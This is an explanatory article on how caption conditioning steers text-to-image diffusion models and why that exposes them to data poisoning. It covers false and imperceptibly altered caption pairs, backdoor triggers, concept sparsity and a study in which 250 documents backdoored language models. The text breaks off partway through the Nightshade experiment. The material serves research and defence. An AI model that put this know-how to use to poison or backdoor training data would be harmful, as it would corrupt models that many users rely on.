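# How text conditioning makes image diffusion models controllable and open to poisoned image-caption pairs

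## How an image generator learns from captioned pictures

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, is the best-known open example, and others include Midjourney and Google's Imagen. Such a model learns what a dog or a cubist painting looks like from training pairs, each made up of an image and a caption, which is some text about the image. Developers take most of these pairs from the open web, in the hundreds of millions or billions, and no one looks at more than a tiny fraction of them. Anyone who can put a picture online can therefore influence what the model later produces for a word. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone does this to make the word produce the wrong thing. Poisoning works through the ordinary training procedure, which starts by adding noise to the images.

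### Learning to remove noise

Most later image generators adapt a recipe from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix random noise into it, a little at each step, until no trace of the image remains. Because the noise is Gaussian (random numbers from a bell curve), there is no need to work through the steps one by one. A single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

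$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, a grid of random numbers the same size as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. On their schedule, the original image has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100, about 0.28 at step 500 and less than 0.01 at the end.

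The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise that was added. In each round of training, the training program picks an image, a step and a grid of noise at random, and adds the noise to the image. It then compares the network's prediction with the true noise number by number, squares the differences, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the total. Because the program added the noise itself, it already has the right answer, and no human has to supply one.

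The network can be trained to predict the slightly cleaner image instead of the noise. Ho and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). Noise prediction with the plain squared error scored 3.17, while the best of the other variants that trained stably scored 13.22. Ho and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the plain error, which shifts training effort towards heavily noised images that are harder to denoise.

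To generate an image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a fraction of that estimate, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats at the next lower step until it reaches the lowest. The starting noise contains no picture, so everything recognisable in the result comes from the network's successive predictions, and therefore from its training images.

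### The caption in the training loss

A model of this kind draws something that resembles its training set, but nobody can tell it what. To steer it, developers add conditioning, an extra input that influences which image comes out. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, wrote the training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) with the caption as a third input:

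$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\;t,\;\tau_\theta(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\,\Big]$$

- $x$ is a training image and $y$ is its caption.
- $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the image in a compressed form, and $z_t$ is that compressed image with noise mixed in up to step $t$.
- $\epsilon$ is the noise that the training program really added.
- $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the caption embedding: lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), that a text encoder computes from the caption.
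- $\epsilon_\theta(\ldots)$ is the network's prediction of the noise from those three inputs, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights.
- The double bars with the small 2s mean the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs, noise and time steps.

Training on this loss links words to how things look. Suppose the noisy image is a brown blur that could be a dog or a cat. A network that ignores the caption has to predict something between the two, which adds some error on every such image. A network whose weights link "dog" in the caption to dog shapes predicts more accurately, so training strengthens that link. Over thousands of pairs, the link becomes strong enough that the word alone can steer pure noise towards a dog. The caption's embedding influences the image through cross-attention layers, where each region of the image draws information from the caption's tokens.

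But the loss doesn't measure whether the caption is true. If enough pictures of cats have "dog" in their captions, drawing cats in response to "dog" lowers the error, and training moves the weights in that direction.

### Compressed images and frozen parts

The compression in the formula reduces the computing time needed for training. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Their alternative, latent diffusion, splits training into two phases. The first trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network that restores the image from it. The second trains the diffusion model on latents only. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image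 by a factor of 8. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, which has 48 times fewer numbers. Noise is added to the latent, the diffusion model removes it, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels.

Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion instead uses a ready-made text encoder and keeps it fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* by members of CompVis, the Munich research group behind the first releases. That encoder is the text half of OpenAI's CLIP model.

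CLIP also learned from captioned web pictures, but through a different training task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs and trained two networks together, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives $N \times N$ combinations. Training then raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step compares every image with 32,767 wrong captions. After training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together in a shared embedding space.

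Usually, the autoencoder and the text encoder are frozen, and training changes only the denoising network. This still holds for models from 2026, though they use newer components. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes the image generator FLUX.2-klein, which uses a frozen language model, Qwen3, instead of CLIP, and a transformer with 3.9 billion parameters as the denoising network. That transformer predicts a velocity (roughly, which way the noisy latent should move next), whereas older models predict the noise. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) reports training a similar model from scratch with both the autoencoder and the Qwen3 text encoder frozen. Developers like to use large language models as text encoders because, as *Lens* (2026) argues, a stronger encoder makes the model follow prompts more closely, learn faster and accept prompts in languages that its training captions never used.

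When the text encoder is frozen, a poisoned image-caption pair damages the denoising network and leaves the encoder unchanged. The embedding of "dog" stays the same, but the network generates a different picture from it. The encoder may still have faults of its own, since CLIP was also trained on web pairs that nobody had checked by hand.

### Where the pairs come from

The best-documented source is LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built it so that groups outside the large companies could train such models. They started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose monthly snapshots each cover around 3 billion pages. From the code of those pages they extracted every image that came with alt text, and they used that text as the caption. Alt text is the description that a browser shows when a picture fails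 to load and that screen readers speak aloud.

Alt text is whatever the owner of the page typed, and most visitors never see it. Some of it describes the picture well, but some consists of product tags or keywords for search engines. Other web sources have similar problems. When Radford and colleagues examined a collection of 100 million Flickr photos, many "titles" were camera-generated file names and some "descriptions" were exposure settings. Only about 15 million photos had a title or description in natural English.

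Billions of pairs have to be cleaned automatically. Schuhmann and colleagues dropped images smaller than 5 kilobytes and texts shorter than five characters, then filtered the rest with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption and image match. The score is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. English pairs had to score at least 0.28 and all others at least 0.26. This filter removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates.

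A filter that strict removes many accidentally bad pairs and should also catch crude sabotage. But it only checks whether CLIP places the image near the text, so a manipulated pair that scores above the threshold enters the dataset regardless of who posted it or why.

LAION-5B is a list of links to images and contains no images itself. Each entry holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few scores. Collections of this kind usually take this form for copyright and storage reasons. People who train on it download the pictures from their original sites, perhaps years later, and ordinarily don't check that each address still leads to the picture that passed the filter.

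Schuhmann and colleagues recommended their collection for academic research only, and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the resulting models. Stable Diffusion was nevertheless trained on subsets of it and released to the public. Scraping on this scale is still common. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes the size and variety of the sources as a large attack surface.

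### Training from scratch and update training

Poisoned pairs can enter a model at two points. The first is training from scratch, which starts with random weights and a very large set of pairs. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, this took 150,000 processor hours, or about $600,000 by an estimate cited in *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). CompVis lists 237,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each for the opening stage, or about 485 million pairs. The English part of LAION-5B holds 2.32 billion, so that stage can have used at most about a fifth of them. Pairs in smaller sets are used more often. The model in *Planning and Rendering in Concert* (2026) had 15 million pairs for its general text-to-image training, and its 240,000 steps of 256 pairs amount to about four passes over the set.

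Update training, also called fine-tuning, continues training an existing model on a new, much smaller dataset. It takes relatively little compute, so developers do it often. CompVis made version 1.2 of Stable Diffusion by resuming from 1.1 on better-looking images, and made both 1.3 and 1.4 by resuming from 1.2. Shan and colleagues name several companies, including NovelAI and Lensa AI, that keep training public models on new images for their own products.

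The size of the training set matters to an attacker. A hundred bad pairs make up 0.1 per cent of an update set of 100,000, the size Shan and colleagues used in their experiments, but less than 0.00002 per cent of a set of 600 million. But a model that is being updated has already learned to associate the word "dog" strongly with dogs from the accurately captioned pictures in its first training, and the bad pairs have to overcome that association.

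### Kinds of poison

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone adds a set of manipulated examples $\mathcal{P}$ to a clean training set $\mathcal{X}$, and the victim unknowingly trains on both. The resulting model performs well in most ordinary use, but the attacker controls what it does in certain situations.

The crudest manipulation is a false caption, such as the alt text "a dog running in snow" on a photograph of a cat. Researchers call such a pair dirty-label poison because a person who saw the two together would notice the mismatch at once. An alignment filter may detect it too.

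Clean-label poison avoids the mismatch. The photograph shows a dog and the caption mentions a dog, but the attacker has altered the pixels, too faintly for the eye, so that inside the model the image registers as something close to a cat. The pair passes a visual check and teaches the wrong lesson anyway. (The term comes from research on classifiers, the programs that sort images into categories, and there it has a slightly different sense. Vassilev and colleagues use it for attackers who cannot control the labels at all. Someone who posts pictures on their own website controls both image and caption, and keeps the caption honest only to escape detection.)

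A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe a face recognition experiment in which researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, causing an otherwise working system to misidentify people wearing them. In an image generator, the trigger is part of the prompt. The prompt "a dog in a park" produces a normal picture of a dog in a park, but adding a certain odd phrase might make a particular company's logo appear in it. Ordinary testing misses this because the testers do not know the phrase. An attacker can plant a backdoor with either false or accurate-looking captions.

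### Why size seemed to be a protection

For years most people in the field thought that very large training sets were safe from poisoning, because experiments on classifiers suggested that an attacker needed a sizeable share of the data. Shan and colleagues cite more than 5 per cent for backdoors and 20 per cent for attacks meant to degrade a model generally, and one backdoor attack on diffusion models required half of the training set. For a model trained on hundreds of millions of images, even 1 per cent means millions of poisoned pictures, which an attacker would have to make and post before they could be scraped.

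Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, which is a good part of why developers accepted unchecked web data. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set at the time.

Both reasons are weaker than they look. Random mistakes largely cancel out, whereas an attacker's examples all push the model in the same direction. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks on uncurated data that succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of it, which would be 4,000 images in a set of 400 million pairs.

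The number of poisoned samples may matter more than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a backdoor that would make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They tested four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

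Those were language models, and a backdoor is in one respect easy to plant. Its trigger is normally rare, so little in the clean data contradicts the poisoned examples. An attacker who wants to change what the model generates for "dog" has to outweigh the correctly captioned pictures of dogs, so the number of poisoned pairs needed depends on how many of those pictures the model has trained on.

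## How a caption word steers the picture in Stable Diffusion

How easily poisoned image-caption pairs can change what Stable Diffusion draws for a word depends on how the network uses that word. The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy latent in stages and then enlarges it. Most of these stages have cross-attention layers, which treat each cell of the latent's grid as one region of the image. The other layers receive only the image and the step number, so the caption affects the picture only through cross-attention.

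### Queries, keys and values

Rombach and colleagues gave each of these layers the attention formula that language models also use:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q=\varphi(z_t)\,W_Q,\qquad K=\tau(y)\,W_K,\qquad V=\tau(y)\,W_V$$

- $\varphi(z_t)$ is the noisy latent after the earlier layers have processed it, with one row of numbers for each image region.
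- $\tau(y)$ is the caption embedding, with one row for each token.
- $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of trained weights. A layer applies the same matrices to every region and every word.
- $Q$ holds one query per region, while $K$ and $V$ hold one key and one value per token.
- $d$ is the number of entries in a query or a key.

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of region and token. The layer computes each score by multiplying the region's query and the token's key entry by entry and adding up the results, so the score is high when the two lists resemble each other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops long lists from producing huge scores. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for that region, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The layer uses these weights to average the tokens' values, then adds the average to the region's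 own numbers.

A real layer does this several times in parallel. Each copy is called a "head" and has its own matrices. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) counts 195 heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1, all of which run at every denoising step.

### A worked example

Take a region in the middle of a picture and a caption with only two tokens, "dog" and "grass". Let the region's query be (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "dog" also (1, 1, 1, 1), and the key for "grass" (1, −1, 1, −1). The raw scores are 4 and 0. Since $d$ is 4, the layer divides them by 2, which gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. The weights are then

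$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}=\frac{7.39}{8.39}\approx 0.88 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{0}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}=\frac{1}{8.39}\approx 0.12$$

Now suppose that a value has three entries, which stand for dog features, cat features and grass features. (In a real model, the entries have no such tidy meanings.) The value for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the value for "grass" is (0, 0, 1). The output for this region is

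$$0.88\times(1,0,0)+0.12\times(0,0,1)=(0.88,\;0,\;0.12)$$

so the layer pushes the region strongly towards a dog. If training on false pairs changes the value for "dog" to (0, 1, 0) and leaves everything else alone, the same calculation gives (0, 0.88, 0.12), and the region becomes a cat. A second region, lower down, has the opposite scores, 0 for "dog" and 2 for "grass", and hardly changes:

| Region | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "grass" | Output before | Output after |
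|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the animal | 0.88 | 0.12 | (0.88, 0, 0.12) | (0, 0.88, 0.12) |
| On the lawn | 0.12 | 0.88 | (0.12, 0, 0.88) | (0, 0.12, 0.88) |

The result is a cat on an unchanged lawn. If the value moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the output on the animal is (0.44, 0.44, 0.12), an equal mix of dog and cat.

If the key for "dog" is instead made identical to the key for "grass", both scores are 0 and both weights 0.5, so the middle region becomes half dog and half grass. The value for "dog" still represents a dog, but the word is no longer tied to its own region. Bae and colleagues likewise write that, in Stable Diffusion, queries and keys determine where a token acts, while the values and the output matrix that follows them determine what it adds there. *ConceptSplit* (2025), which presents a method for teaching a model several new objects at once, supports this with measurements.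 Training that changed the keys made attention noisy and disrupted, whether or not the values also changed, whereas changing only the values left the link between words and regions intact.

### How attention maps give control

Because each token has its own key and value, a model can follow prompts that describe scenes missing from its training set. Given "a dog on the moon", some regions of the image draw mostly on "dog" and others on "moon", and each word adds what the model learned about it from other pictures. The words don't act entirely independently, because the text encoder processes the whole prompt first, and neighbouring words influence each embedding. The "dog" in "hot dog" therefore has a different embedding from the "dog" in "a dog in the snow".

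The weights for one token, laid out on the image grid, form an attention map that is bright where regions draw heavily on that token and dark elsewhere. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues plotted such maps for a prompt that mentions a bear and a bird in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). The regions that formed the bear drew mainly on the word "bear". The maps from early denoising steps already showed the layout of the finished picture.

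Hertz and colleagues used this to edit pictures without retraining. They generated an image from one prompt, such as "a big red bicycle", and stored its attention maps. They then generated another image from the same starting noise with the prompt "a big red car", replacing the new maps with the stored ones but keeping the new values. This method turned a lemon cake into a pumpkin cake with the same shape and background. When they changed the word and reused only the starting noise, they got a completely different cake.

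When Hertz and colleagues kept the bicycle's maps through all the steps, the car took on the shape of a bicycle, so they had to stop using the maps partway through. Scaling a single word's map up or down changed how fluffy a ball looked or how much snow covered a mountain. They ran all of these experiments on Google's Imagen, not Stable Diffusion, and present the results as example pictures.

This edit carries out the worked example in a real model. The attention weights stay the same but the value changes, so a different object appears in the same place. Hertz and colleagues changed the value by typing a different word. Training on poisoned pairs can produce the same swap for everyone who types the old word, because it changes the matrix that computes that word's value.

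### How false pairs change a word

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a cat on a lawn with the caption "a dog on grass". The network's noise prediction for this pair is slightly wrong because the values from the caption push the animal towards a dog. Training corrects every parameter that contributed to the error. The size of the correction through each word's value depends on its attention weight, so if a region gives "dog" a weight of 0.88 and "grass" 0.12, 88 per cent of its correction goes through "dog". Even a cat-shaped region is likely to match the key for "dog" better than the key for "grass", so most of the change affects "dog", the word the attacker wants to alter.

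The loss doesn't measure whether a caption is true, so training adjusts the model in the same way for accurate and false captions. The text encoder might be able to detect a mismatch between cat pictures and the word "dog", but training doesn't use it to evaluate the model's output.

Cross-attention layers readily take up new material when a model is customised. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, taught Stable Diffusion new concepts from as few as four images each, including "moongate", a circular garden gate. When they trained the whole denoising network, the weights in the cross-attention layers changed much more than the rest, although these layers hold only 5 per cent of the parameters. They then trained only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the two matrices that receive the text (for personal items such as someone's own pet, they also trained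 an embedding for a new placeholder word). This worked about as well as training everything, and each new concept took 75 megabytes to store, compared with 3 gigabytes for a fully retrained model. *Textual Localization* (2024) compared the matrices inside the layers over six concepts and found the largest change in $W_V$, which fits its role in determining what a word looks like.

These experiments used accurate image-caption pairs to add a concept. They show where a change is likely to occur, but not how many false pairs it would take to change what the model generates for a word it has already learned.

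Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) examined the attention maps of poisoned models in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on image-caption pairs that linked the word "bird" to the visual features of a chandelier, keeping the text encoder and autoencoder fixed. For the prompt "a photo of bird", the updated model drew a chandelier, and the attention map for "bird" had a chandelier's outline. Another copy, in which they had poisoned "fish" to produce bicycles, still drew birds, and its attention map for "bird" still showed a bird.

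At first sight the chandelier-shaped map seems to conflict with the worked example, in which only the value changed and the weights stayed put. But the queries come from the image as it forms. Once the first denoising steps have pushed the latent towards a chandelier, later steps compute their queries from chandelier-shaped regions, and the map follows. A clear attention map therefore shows that a word is tied to a coherent object, but it can't show that the object is the right one. (When an attacker poisons hundreds of words at once, the maps dissolve into noise.)

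### Why similar words change too

$W_V$ contains no separate entry for each word. It is a single matrix that multiplies every token's embedding, so a correction meant for "dog" alters the values of other words as well. Some algebra shows by how much. Let $c$ be the embedding of "dog", $a$ its attention weight in a region, $g$ the direction in which that region's output raises the error, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. In the simplest case, one step changes the matrix by

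$$\Delta W_V=-\eta\,a\,c^{\top}g$$

For any other word with embedding $c'$, the value then changes by

$$c'\,\Delta W_V=-\eta\,a\,(c'\cdot c)\,g$$

The value moves in the same direction $g$ as for "dog", by an amount that depends on $c'\cdot c$, the similarity of the two embeddings. Suppose all embeddings have length 1. If "puppy" has a similarity of 0.8 with "dog", its value moves 80 per cent as far as the value for "dog". A word with a similarity of 0.1, perhaps "teapot", moves 10 per cent as far. The same argument applies to the keys.

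This sharing is useful in normal training. A model that has seen few pictures of a rare breed can draw it reasonably well because "dog" and the names of other breeds have already shaped the matrix. With poisoned pairs, the same sharing spreads the damage. How much of the damage remains depends on the other training data, because accurately captioned pictures of puppies produce corrections that pull the value for "puppy" back.

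Kumari and colleagues saw this spread with harmless data. After training on moongates alone, their model produced pictures that looked like moongates for the prompt "photo of a moon". Training it on one particular tortoise plushy could make every plushy resemble that toy. They largely prevented the damage by adding 200 ordinary images whose captions were close to the new one (above 0.85 similarity in CLIP's text space). These cases are severe, though, because the affected word appears inside the new caption. *AlignIT* (2024) found more broadly that existing customisation methods also changed the keys and values of words other than the one they were meant to teach. Ding and colleagues cite Shan and colleagues' finding that poisoning one concept also damages related ones.

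### What guidance does to a wrong association

At normal strength, a caption has a fairly weak influence on the image, and users generally want prompts followed more closely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without text. When it generates an image, the program gets both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

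$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,(\epsilon_{c}-\epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ the prediction without it, and $s$ the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_c-w\,\epsilon_{\varnothing}$, so $s=7.5$ is $w=6.5$ in their notation.) At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the result is $\epsilon_c$. Above 1, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the model also moves away from what it would have produced without a prompt. This makes the images clearer but less varied.

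Now suppose that poisoned pairs have shifted the prediction for "dog" by some error $\delta$, and that the prediction without text is unchanged. The guided prediction becomes

$$\epsilon_{\varnothing}+s\,(\epsilon_{c}+\delta-\epsilon_{\varnothing})=\tilde{\epsilon}+s\,\delta$$

With a guidance weight of 7.5, the program multiplies any error that poisoning causes in the network's prediction with text by 7.5. For example, the network might predict 0.20 for one number in the noise grid without text, and 0.24 with a correctly learned "dog". Guidance then gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. If poisoning has lowered the second prediction to 0.23, guidance gives 0.425. The error has grown from 0.01 to 0.075, and the next denoising step starts from a latent that already contains it.

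Guidance multiplies correct and false associations equally, so it doesn't increase the proportion that is false. A word whose associations are mostly correct will still mostly produce the right object. But guidance makes a half-learned association visible in the picture, when at a weight of 1 it might have been too weak to notice among everything else that shapes the image. Lowering the weight would reduce the effect of the poison, but the model would then follow the whole prompt less closely. The assumption about the prediction without text is also only approximate, since training with empty captions includes the poisoned images. But those images are a small part of everything the model trains on without text, and they can be a much larger part of what it sees for one word.

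### Where concepts sit in the layers

If a small, separate set of weights stored the appearance of "dog", defenders could inspect or repair those weights alone. Bae and colleagues searched for such sets in the value path of Stable Diffusion. For each head, they multiplied $W_V$ by the output matrix that follows it and used singular value decomposition to split the product into components. Each component responds to one direction in the text embedding and writes one pattern into the image. They then ranked the components by how differently each responded to paired prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style".

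A small share of the components accounted for most of each difference. Scaling the top 10 per cent strengthened or weakened a style, and removing the top 15 to 20 per cent eliminated nudity while preserving other features. Removing more than 30 per cent could harm overall image quality. Most concepts had largely separate sets of components, but those for Van Gogh and Monet overlapped. This overlap is further evidence that training on one concept can affect related concepts, because they share some weights.

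The separation is far from complete. Removing the top 20 per cent of nudity components from Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the share of images that a nudity detector flagged from 25 to 4 per cent on a prompt collection called I2P. On one version of Ring-A-Bell, a collection of prompts built to defeat such removals, the share fell from 98 to 41 per cent. Another editing method, RECE, brought it down to 11 per cent on the same prompts. A suitably worded prompt could evidently still call up much of the concept, so someone who repaired a poisoned word this way couldn't assume that the false association had gone.

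In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about models that replace the U-Net with a transformer, a stack of near-identical blocks. They measured how much each word contributes to the image in each block, which is essentially the attention weight times the value, as in the worked example. To check that the top-ranked blocks mattered, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the other blocks still received "the Batman walking through a desert".

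Zarei and colleagues found that the number of blocks carrying a concept varied by model and by subject. In PixArt-α, a transformer that still uses ordinary cross-attention, withholding the artist's name from four blocks was enough to remove about 80 per cent of the artists' styles they tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities were concentrated in few blocks, while animals were spread more widely. A repair limited to a few blocks might therefore work better for a celebrity's poisoned name than for the poisoned word "dog", although the study tested the removal of ordinary concepts and not the repair of poisoned ones.

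Part of this knowledge may lie outside attention, in the transformer blocks' feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. *FocusDiT* (2026) reports that these layers also store concepts in image generators. If so, the value delivers a signal that later layers turn into detailed shapes. False pairs can alter both the attention and feed-forward layers, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights of the denoising network.

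### Conditions other than text

Cross-attention accepts any input that an encoder can turn into a list of embeddings. Rombach and colleagues also used it for class labels and for layouts, in which labelled boxes mark where objects should go. ControlNet lets users supply an image as a condition, such as an outline, a depth map or the pose of a figure, to fix shapes and positions that are hard to describe in words. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ControlNet among the advances in controllable generation.

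To train such a model, developers need a control image and a caption for each picture. The training error still measures only how well the network predicts the noise, so a misleading control image should be able to teach a false association, as a misleading caption does. This is a deduction from the training method, not an experimental finding. Attackers may find control images harder to tamper with than captions, because developers can compute outlines and depth maps from the pictures themselves.

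### Joint attention in newer models

Most leading image generators no longer have separate cross-attention layers. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced the replacement with Stable Diffusion 3. Their network joins the text tokens and the image tokens (small patches of the latent) into one long sequence, and every token can draw on every other. FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image work in a similar way, and *TIDE* (2026) reports that most current state-of-the-art models do. With subscripts $i$ for image and $t$ for text, the formula is the same as before, but the scores now fall into four blocks:

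$$QK^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}Q_iK_i^{\top} & Q_iK_t^{\top}\\[2pt] Q_tK_i^{\top} & Q_tK_t^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

In the upper right block, image regions draw on words, as they did through cross-attention in older models. In the upper left, image regions draw on each other, which a U-Net handles in separate self-attention layers. In the lower left, words draw on the image, which has no equivalent in older models. In *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined all four blocks in the Stable Diffusion 3 series and FLUX.1. In their analysis, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens and 333 text tokens, so each row of attention weights covers 4,429 tokens.

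Words now share the weights with the rest of the image. In the worked example, suppose the region can also draw on a neighbouring region with a scaled score of 2. The weights become about 0.47 for "dog", 0.06 for "grass" and 0.47 for the neighbour. Changing the value for "dog" then has roughly half as much direct effect on this region in this layer. But if the neighbour drew on "dog" in an earlier layer, it also passes on the change.

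Shin and colleagues found that the part of attention where image regions draw on words still produces maps that locate objects, and does so more precisely than in SDXL, a later U-Net version of Stable Diffusion. The maps are noisier in larger models, and for local edits they used only the five network blocks with the most accurate maps. Editing by prompt still works, but Hertz and colleagues' method needed changes. Copying the entire attention map from one prompt to another pairs text tokens with the wrong values, which can change the picture in unwanted ways. Shin and colleagues avoided this by copying only the queries and keys of the image tokens.

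A larger difference is that joint-attention models change the text representation inside the network. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same frozen embedding of "dog". A joint-attention model also starts with the output of a frozen text encoder, but its denoising network has trainable weights for the text tokens and updates those tokens in every block, partly from the image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that the text tokens come to carry information about the current state of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 also feeds in the prompt as a single summary embedding, which adjusts the layers directly but holds only coarse information.

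These models are also exposed to false image-caption pairs. They too learn from captioned images, their training error doesn't measure whether a caption is true, and all words share the same matrices. Predicting a velocity instead of the noise doesn't change this, because Esser and colleagues show that the velocity error is the noise error with different weights on the noise levels. When a program combines predictions with and without the prompt, guidance still multiplies the learned difference between them.

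How far a change spreads is less certain. The algebra for "puppy" used the similarity of two frozen embeddings. That holds for the first block of a joint-attention model, but afterwards the similarity depends on text tokens that the network has modified, and poisoning can affect how it modifies them. Over dozens of blocks, two words that start close together might move apart or closer. Poisoning these models could also take more or fewer false pairs, since they have more trainable weights that handle text but also spread some concepts across many blocks. The chandelier experiment can't settle either question because it used the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

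Attacks on the text encoders of newer models give partial evidence. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, planted backdoors in it by training small add-ons amounting to less than 0.2 per cent of the encoders' parameters. They also describe an earlier attack on FLUX that turned dogs into cats through a single encoder. So a joint-attention network will draw the wrong object when it receives the wrong embedding. These attackers could modify the encoders directly, but someone who only posts captioned pictures online has to change the denoising network through its ordinary training.

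## Mislabelled pairs and how few are needed to change one word

In the first experiment of the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues used the crudest kind of poison, images with false captions. They found that a few hundred of these mislabelled pairs can be enough to change what a model draws for a word.

### Concept sparsity

Most of the hundreds of millions of pairs in a training set have almost no effect on what the model draws for "dog", because their captions mention neither dogs nor anything similar. A poisoned pair competes mainly with the accurate pairs for the same concept, and there are far fewer of these. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity.

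Shan and colleagues measured how often words appear in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B selected for attractive images. About 0.1 per cent of the captions contain "dog" and 0.04 per cent contain "fantasy". More than nine in ten nouns are rarer than "fantasy". The researchers also made a broader count that includes captions with related words, such as "puppy" or "husky" for "dog", judging relatedness by the distance between CLIP embeddings. The broader count is probably the better guide to how much clean data the poison has to overcome, because all words share the same cross-attention matrices, so a picture of a puppy also affects how the model draws a dog.

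Related captions can make a large difference to what a model learns about a word. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, studied how often a person or art style must appear in the training data before Stable Diffusion can imitate it. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, because the model drew her well although they had counted only 172 pictures of her. But another 12,177 pictures had captions with an older spelling, "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings nearly identical embeddings (a similarity of 0.96).

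Counting captions can also overestimate how many images show a concept. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60 per cent of the images whose captions named a person or style actually showed it. If the proportion is similar for everyday objects, many of the "dog" pairs in a web dataset do little to counteract poisoned ones.

### The experiment with false captions

Shan and colleagues chose 121 concepts, some objects and some art styles. For each, they picked a destination concept that the poisoned model should draw instead. They then made dirty-label pairs by matching captions that mentioned the first concept with ordinary pictures of the second.

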